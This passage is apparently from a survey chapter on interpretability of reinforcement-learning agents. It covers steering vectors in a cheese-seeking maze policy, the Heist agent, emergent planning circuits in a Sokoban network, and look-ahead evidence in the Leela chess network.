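Other work has tried to remove this failure. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a training method called ACE, continues to learn on levels where the coin has been moved, but receives no reward information there. Such training could fix the behaviour without showing what the original network had represented. Because the CoinRun result is now so well known, a fair attempt at problem 8.7 would probably need a new agent, examined by people who don't know what its training levels had in common.

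### How the mouse chooses

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents in much more detail. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and either moves in one of four directions or stays still, with no memory of earlier moves. Langosco's team had trained 15 such networks, varying the size of the top-right region where the cheese could be placed. For this one, the region was five squares by five.

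The mouse often goes for cheese that lies outside the top-right region. To find out when it does so, the team ran it in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded those where the cheese was in the top-right region and those where the routes to the cheese and the corner never diverged. Each of the remaining 5,239 mazes had a decision square, where the mouse had to choose between the two routes. It reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes.

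Mini and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese from a weighted sum of measurements. Three measurements had stable effects:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger each factor was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Together, the factors predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

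The third measurement, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is surprising because a mouse that gets its reward sooner by taking a shorter route should respond only to the number of steps. Cheese on the other side of a wall may be close in a straight line and still a long walk away. The team took this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence is fairly weak, since accuracy drops only to 81.7% without the third measurement. When the team repeated the analysis on the other networks, its weight was zero for three of them and had the opposite sign for a fourth. Removing the cheese's distance from the corner lowers accuracy much more, to 75.9%.

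Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The statistics fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a mouse with a single rule that weighs closeness to the corner against the length of the walk. They also leave more than a sixth of the outcomes unexplained. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later found a similar bias towards the top right in a maze-trained network, along with features for walls and pathways. Researchers had to intervene on the network itself to learn more about what the mouse was pursuing.

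### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The team looked at these grids while moving the cheese around a maze and found eleven channels whose positive activations moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive at the cheese's position and negative elsewhere.

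They tested the channels by resampling, a form of activation patching. They took the eleven channels' activations from a run on one maze and copied them into a run on another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even if all the walls are different. Activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as though the cheese had moved there.

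Across 200 mazes, copying the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The channels therefore carry information about the cheese that the network uses, but they must also carry something else, or the second figure would be close to zero.

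The results were less clear when the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the eleven cheese channels, the average change was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese placed at random. For eleven other channels chosen at random, it was 0.60% and 0.54%. As expected, only the cheese channels were sensitive to where the cheese was. But even with the cheese in the same place, copying the cheese channels changed the mouse's action probabilities more than copying the others did. The team suspected that they had picked channels with unusually large effects. Averaging over all squares also hides a big change at the one square where the mouse has to choose.

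In the best-known experiment, the team set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they chose by trying several on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited position. It did so more reliably when that part was near its usual route to the top right.

The published figures for this are easy to misread as success rates. For each square of the maze, the team took the shortest path from the start and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

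*P* = (π₀ × π₁ × … × πₜ₋₁)^(1/*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps and each π is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at that step. With four steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and *P* is 0.78. The root stops long paths from scoring badly merely because they are long. *P* averaged 0.647 over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes when the team edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

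If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. These averages don't give the share of attempts that succeed, because the mouse might still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, which this measure doesn't count. They are more useful for comparisons. The average fell as the target got further from the route to the top-right corner, but at every distance it was higher than for the unedited network. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

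### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's first successful edit was even simpler. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper, describe how they calculated a "cheese vector". They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

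*cheese vector* = *activations with cheese* − *activations without cheese*

Suppose the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector would be (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the activations were (4, 2) after the mouse had moved, subtracting the vector would give (3, 1), and the rest of the network would use those numbers.

At the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations of the maze without cheese, which would prove nothing. But the team kept subtracting the same vector wherever the mouse went, and at those other squares the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that (3, 1) is what the network would have produced without cheese. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent.

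However, adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place. On this account, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, but adding it has little effect because the network has already detected the cheese there. Suppose, for illustration, that later layers respond the same way to any cheese signal above 1, and that real cheese produces a signal of 3. Subtracting 3 eliminates the response, while adding 3 raises the signal to 6 and leaves the response unchanged.

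Two findings support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Subtracting the vector often made the mouse behave exactly as if the team had removed the cheese. In a few mazes the mouse behaved differently, so hiding the cheese can't be the vector's only effect.

Turner, who supervised the project, then looked for a second vector to check whether the first had been a fluke. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when an open path led all the way to the corner. Turner therefore opened such a path in a maze, ran the network on both versions, and subtracted the original's activations from the altered version's. Adding the difference drew the mouse to the top-right corner, even in some mazes where it would normally have stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked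 in another. When Turner added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

This time adding the vector worked, but subtracting it did not. The vector doesn't correspond to an object, so hiding an object can't explain the difference, and Turner wrote, "I wish I knew why." In one maze, half the vector had a small effect, the whole vector had a strong one, and twenty times the vector sent the mouse down and to the left. The cheese vector also worked in all the other networks whose mice ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with cheese in a two-by-two region.

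The hidden-cheese explanation makes it harder to claim that the team had found the mouse's goal. A reader of the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a target, and that the target's position is an input to that computation. On this view, any goal will look like ordinary information-processing once someone traces it far enough.

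That reply is reasonable as a definition, but the reader's description fits the experiments better. They show that the network records where the cheese is and that changing this record can redirect the mouse. They don't show how later layers weigh the cheese against the corner, and that weighing is where one would expect to find a preference. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* acknowledges that the team did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of the channels. The experiments also didn't show whether the mouse plans its route, a question researchers later studied in agents that play Sokoban. The study answers much of problem 8.5 by identifying one input to the misdirected behaviour and showing that it has a causal effect, but the mechanism that chooses between the two destinations is still unknown.

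### From mazes to language models

From the start, the team wanted to go beyond mazes. They proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that the same kind of subtraction could deeply change a model's behaviour without retraining. For example, researchers could run a language model on one prompt that invites a nice reply and another that doesn't, use the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add that vector while the model answers other prompts.

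In January 2023, when the cheese vector had worked on only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% probability that this would work on language models. The estimate fell to 35% on 4 March, after attempts to find other vectors in the maze had failed, and rose to 65% on 9 March after further results and some reading of related work. On 13 May the group published a post on steering OpenAI's language model GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector. A paper on the method, which they called activation addition, followed in August, two months before the maze paper. By January 2024 a version of the technique was working on Meta's Llama 2.

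After Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a language model with activations altered so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner added a complaint to the original post that the maze paper and the GPT-2 paper were "under-cited/-credited" in the growing field of activation engineering. The dates support part of this complaint, since the maze experiments did come first. The recorded probabilities also show that the maze results affected how promising the idea seemed for language models.

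But steering vectors predate the maze work. Mini and colleagues took the term from a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, who had extracted such vectors from language models and used differences between them to change the style of a sentence. Earlier work on a "truth vector" in language models also inspired the cheese vector. The idea therefore passed from language models to the maze agent and then back to language models. The maze work showed that a difference between just two runs could redirect an agent, in a setting where anyone could see whether the edit had worked. It is harder to judge whether later researchers gave this work too little credit, and Turner has an obvious interest in the answer.

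### An agent with several goals

The mouse's maze has only one object to reach. A master's student at the University of Cape Town later studied an agent with several. In the Procgen game Heist, an agent must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than the mouse's, and compared its activations with different objects at the same place in a T-shaped maze.

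The same channels were active for all three keys and the gem, and no channel was specific to one object. As the agent moved through the maze, the average activations for the different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. The activations differed mainly in their overall level.

If the level of activation indicates the target, then raising or lowering it everywhere might change the target. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the agent could walk straight to any of the four objects. Without intervention, it collected the blue key first in 93% of runs, consistent with the order it had learned. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52%. The agent could still navigate, and this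 crude edit worked much better than vectors of the kind Mini and colleagues had used. However, it is hard to predict which number will lead to which object, and the student could not fully explain why lowering the activations favours the red key.

The proposed mechanism is that strongly negative activations mark parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end, with a jump each time the agent collected something. Raising all the activations would therefore make an early stage of the game resemble a later one, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. To test this, the student set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although the other three were open. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to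 keep it out of a chosen arm, whichever object was there.

The student also trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers, following a recipe from work on image classifiers, to check whether separate features for each object were hidden in the shared channels. The autoencoders didn't find any. Their dictionary entries had the same pattern as the original channels, and a single entry could redirect the agent towards several different objects. This is decent evidence that the objects really do share channels, but it doesn't rule out separate features, because the dictionaries had only four entries for every channel and a different autoencoder might have divided the activations differently.

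Some of the edits also pushed activations outside their normal range. When the student changed a single position in a channel or autoencoder entry, most of the values that redirected the agent lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such an edit may exploit a quirk of the weights that has no effect in ordinary play. The experiment with zeros is more convincing because zero is within the normal range. Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network playing one game, and the details of individual channels changed between versions.

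The mouse had channels that tracked its one target, but the Heist agent had none specific to any of its four. The Heist network may have shared its channels because it had several goals to track. It also had a third as many convolutional layers and trained for about four times as many steps, and either difference could be responsible. Training the same small network on the cheese maze would help distinguish between these explanations.

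## How does a Sokoban agent plan without a built-in world model?

The maze experiments left open whether the mouse planned its route or only reacted to what was nearby. Nanda's list includes this question about model-free agents as Problem 8.15. Programs such as MuZero plan by running a search algorithm on an explicit model of the game. If a model-free agent plans, an ordinary network must have developed that ability during training. The best evidence that this can happen comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

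### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. A push that looks helpful can also block the way to another target. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the level. Most levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area.

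*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent that the later studies examined. The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers with 32 channels each. These recurrent layers carry a memory from one move to the next, stored in grids with the same layout as the board, so each square has its own place in memory. Before every move, the network runs through the layers three times, and each pass feeds the last layer's output back into the first. The network is not explicitly designed to simulate moves or compare possible futures.

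The agent solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large ResNet and 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. Making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels gave its network more passes over the same picture, and it then solved about 5% more of those levels. An LSTM without the grid-shaped memory didn't benefit from the extra steps.

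Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra computation time, and their agent did all three. But a network that had learned many good rules of thumb might do the same, so the result was a reason to examine the agent's internals.

### A definition that researchers can test

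Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, needed a definition of planning that didn't assume an explicit world model. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it chooses its actions by considering plans that it has formed and evaluated by their predicted consequences. This gives three conditions:

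- the agent forms plans
- it evaluates them by predicting what they would lead to
- the plans influence what it does

The team trained its own copy of the agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and looked for evidence of each condition.

### Reading the plan

Since a move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and they defined two concepts for each square. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can work out the correct values only after the episode ends, so a probe that predicts them earlier is predicting the agent's future behaviour.

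They trained linear probes of two sizes. A 1x1 probe receives the 32 activations at one square and has only 160 parameters. A 3x3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding squares. They also trained baseline probes on the contents of the same board squares, to check whether a probe could predict the answer without the network's activations.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The team therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most instances of a value and raises few false alarms, and averaged it over the five values. For example, the 1x1 baseline for the agent's approach scored 0.90 on "never", 0.23 on "right" and zero on the other three, for an average of 0.23.

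| Concept | Probe | Average F1 from the network's three layers | Average F1 from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1x1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3x3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1x1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3x3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Making the probe larger improved the baseline much more than it did the probes on the network. This suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

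The arrows also showed how the plans developed over the first few passes. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In some levels, the first route was short but impossible, and a longer one that worked replaced it. Bush and colleagues compared this process to a parallel search from both ends. They describe this evidence as qualitative, and many of the examples come from levels they designed to make the process easy to see.

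They also made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and measured the plans' accuracy during those passes. The F1 scores rose, so the plan was improving even though the board had not changed. The agent began to benefit from extra time in the same period of training that the probes became accurate.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. A trained probe has a vector *w* for each value of its concept, and adding that vector to a square's activations *g* pushes the network towards representing that value there:

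*g*′ = *g* + *w*

The team designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test a box's route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

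| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked nearly a third of the time in most cases, and probe vectors worked much more often. Almost any disturbance on the short route can therefore sometimes send the agent the other way. In another set of levels, which the agent could otherwise solve only after standing still, similar edits let it succeed without the delay.

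In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of this test. They used difficult levels from the standard collection and tried to change individual moves at 24,000 points. Edits to the box plan worked 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't obviously trap the box. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The box plans therefore matter in realistic levels, but the earlier near-perfect results for the agent's route depend partly on levels designed to offer an alternative.

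### Why the agent walks in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a small loop and returned to where it started without touching a box. They called this pacing and suspected that training had favoured it because each extra move gives the network three more passes before it has to make a push it can't undo. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points, but finishing a level earns ten, so a few extra steps are worthwhile if they prevent a push that would make the level unsolvable.

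Most of the 13,702 loops in one set of levels began in the first five moves, which fits this explanation. The plans were also poor when a loop began. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box probe was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per move during loops and by 0.60 outside them.

Experiments gave stronger evidence that the loops did not serve to move the agent somewhere useful, because standing still was a good substitute for them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. Another test made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 moves or more.

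The team also trained new agents that could stand still for a reduced penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more often they stood still, while the total steps spent looping or standing still remained about the same. The share of levels solved ranged from 70% to 60% across these agents, so the change did some harm. Some loops are probably accidental, and once a level has become impossible, the agent also circles until time runs out.

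### How the weights build a plan

Probes show that a plan is present, but not how the network constructs it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of how the same trained network does this. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that 59, which they called path channels, store future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right if one is there.

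Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network store two plans for one square, such as pushing one box rightward across it now and another downward across it later. When the first push is over, the later plan moves into the short-term channel.

The plan grows through the network's convolutional filters, also called kernels, in a process with four parts:

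1. Kernels that receive the picture of the board start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so the network tends to try straight routes first.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and cancel it.
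4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The grid below gives a small example of how these parts work together. It shows a corner of a larger board, with open floor above and to the left of the box, so the agent can push the box right or down.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **B** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
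| **C** | target | wall | wall | wall |

The correct plan is to push the box down twice. Suppose that the network starts with a rightward push at A1, next to the box, and a downward push at B1, next to the target. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every activation be 1, 0 or −1, and apply these rules on each pass:

- A 1 spreads to the next empty square along its direction, or back to the square before it.
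- A wall becomes −1 when a path runs into it.
- A −1 spreads back to the square before it and replaces whatever is there.
- "Down" can't become active at A1 while "right" is active there.

| Pass | Right at A1 | Right at A2 | Right at A3 | Right at A4 (wall) | Down at A1 | Down at B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
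| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The rightward plan grows until it hits the wall on pass 3, and by pass 6 the network has erased it. The path from the target can then reach the box, which completes the correct plan. The real network uses continuous values and several channels for each direction, and it can extend a path by more than one square per pass because each of its three layers can add a square.

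To test the withdrawal step directly, the team searched 512 levels for moments when a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative activation, then reran those moments with the negative value made positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team thinks the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as settling competition between directions.

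### How much remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their 2025 work a partial reverse-engineering. They could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. To measure how much different channels matter, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier passes but let the network recompute it from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The unexplained channels therefore seem to matter much less for long plans, although they aren't useless.

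The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

The main parts of the mechanism seem to recur across training runs. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most of them had the clear pattern of competition between directions. However, all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

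### Is this really search?

A sceptic could say that Bush and colleagues found square-by-square plans because they trained probes to find them. A network can contain information about the future that isn't part of a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about language models, where such information may just be useful for the current prediction. Bush and colleagues' own work on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, partly supports this objection. Their probe for the agent's approach direction found little in that game. The team found a concept that worked only after some experimenting, and it covered just the next 16 moves.

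Some probes also failed in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues tested a rival idea, that the network stores its plan as a list of moves such as "left, then left, then up". They trained probes on a whole layer's activations to predict the action one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the successful 1x1 probes.

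The 2025 study answers the sceptic better because it found the plan without relying on probes. It also showed that the sceptic was partly right, since the earlier probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Editing the path channels for boxes and the agent changed the next move in 88.1% of cases. For the agent's own movements, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Editing some other channels changed the move almost 100% of the time, but those channels come just before the network's choice of action, so this result is little evidence of planning.

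The team also used their account to fix a failure. The original network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because activations faded as a path grew longer. When the team multiplied the weights that update and maintain the path by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. This change would probably not have helped if the path channels had only reflected a decision made elsewhere.

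It is less clear whether this process counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. The extra time a level required also didn't track the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

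The 2025 findings fit that definition better, but not completely. The network develops competing routes, rejects blocked ones and selects among the rest, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. In one test, the team planted two partial paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of completion. The network selected the longer path because that path's activation was stronger when it arrived. It normally selects short routes only because they tend to connect first.

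This still counts as planning by Bush and colleagues' definition. There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and that these plans influence its actions. The evidence for the remaining condition, that it evaluates its plans, is weaker, but the network does predict at least one consequence, that a route will run into an obstacle, and changes its plan accordingly. The agent has also learned part of a world model, since its extension kernels encode which square a box will reach after a push.

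Taufeeque and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the path activations act as a learned measure of how good each action is. But the evidence for a separate goal is much weaker than the evidence for a planning mechanism, because the activations don't include the cost of each step and nobody has shown that the agent would pursue this supposed goal when it conflicts with the reward.

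*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter test for language models, which requires an internal feature to cause both the planned output and the model's preparation for it. The edits to box routes nearly meet this standard, because the agent must walk to the correct side of a box before pushing it along the longer route, and an edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level.

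### Other networks and later work

Bush and colleagues also looked for plans in a Sokoban-trained ResNet, which has no memory between moves, and their probes found both concepts. The box plans were clearest at about the tenth of its 24 blocks and the agent's route at about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network first computes where the boxes should go. Bush and colleagues describe these results, and those from Mini PacMan, as preliminary. Separate work on a chess network that represents future moves studied look-ahead, but not whether the network plans more generally.

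*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probe to compare new Sokoban agents with two and four layers. At first, the probes recovered more of the four-layer agent's future moves, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two agents performed almost equally well. A shallow network can apparently finish its plan after it starts moving, if it has a memory to carry the plan forward. This fits the earlier finding about pacing, but the probe results don't show that the two networks build their plans in the same way.

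*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving agents for their own plans and their predictions about surrounding vehicles. No published study seems to have traced a planning mechanism through the weights of any other kind of agent in as much detail as the Sokoban work.

AI systems can now reproduce much of the Sokoban research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents Bush and colleagues' question, the game and a trained network, but withheld the findings and blocked internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. The underlying language models may have been trained on the paper, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because other research systems built on models from the same companies recovered less than a fifth of the findings. The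 agents were good at finding concepts with probes but weaker at using those concepts to change the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

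## Do chess networks look ahead?

The Sokoban agent plans without an opponent. Looking ahead is harder in chess because a plan has to work against the other side's best reply. Problems 8.1 to 8.4 on Nanda's list concern AlphaZero-style networks that play chess and similar board games.

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations. The network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning in the positions the search reaches. The search looks ahead by design, and researchers wanted to know whether the network also does so by itself when it receives a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. This is plausible because the network is trained to match the moves the search ends up favouring, and predicting what the search will find would help it do that.

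### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network that had never seen a human game had learned human chess concepts. The researchers took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained linear probes for each concept on all 20 layers of the network, at many points during a million training steps. A penalty kept most of each probe's weights at zero so that the probe could not do much computation of its own. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board and probes to predict random numbers.

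The probes found many of the concepts in the network. For Stockfish's overall score, they reached an *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers. An *r*² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Accuracy on this score was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

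The probes also gave a first hint of look-ahead. One of them predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose through the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. The evidence is fairly weak because a network might recognise common mating patterns without working out any moves.

McGrath and colleagues cautioned that a probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Testing this by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is under attack but is also shielding its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. A low score is also ambiguous, because a probe with few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the same information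 elsewhere.

### Finding puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened directly on a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word, so every square has its own activations. The final score for a move depends only on the activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The team guessed that the network would also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

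A player can choose many chess moves by rule of thumb, so ordinary positions would have been a poor test. The team started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. As a stand-in for simple heuristics, they used a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of 10% or less.
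- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The immediate result is the loss of a knight, but White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

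### Evidence that Leela represents the third move

For activation patching, the team needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer worked. They generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn, and picked one that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network. They then ran Leela on the original position while copying in the activations of one square, at one layer, from the altered version.

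In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ only at h6, so, as expected, copying that square's activations had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook would land two turns later. In the late layers, it came from g6, where the knight was about to land.

The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The team measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, and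 the team doesn't know why.

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between their squares. In a transformer, attention heads move this information. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which controls how much information passes from one to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12, a head in the twelfth layer, was the one that carried information from the third move's landing square to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together lowered the odds much less.

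Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. The team found 22 heads whose weights follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square. They left the link to the rook's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

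The team then trained a probe with the same structure as an attention head. It takes the activations *h*₁ at the first move's landing square and gives every square *y* a score, apart from a constant:

*score*(*y*) = (*U* *h*_y) · (*V* *h*₁)

*U* and *V* are tables of learned weights, and the probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it was right 15% of the time, so most of its success depends on what Leela has learned.

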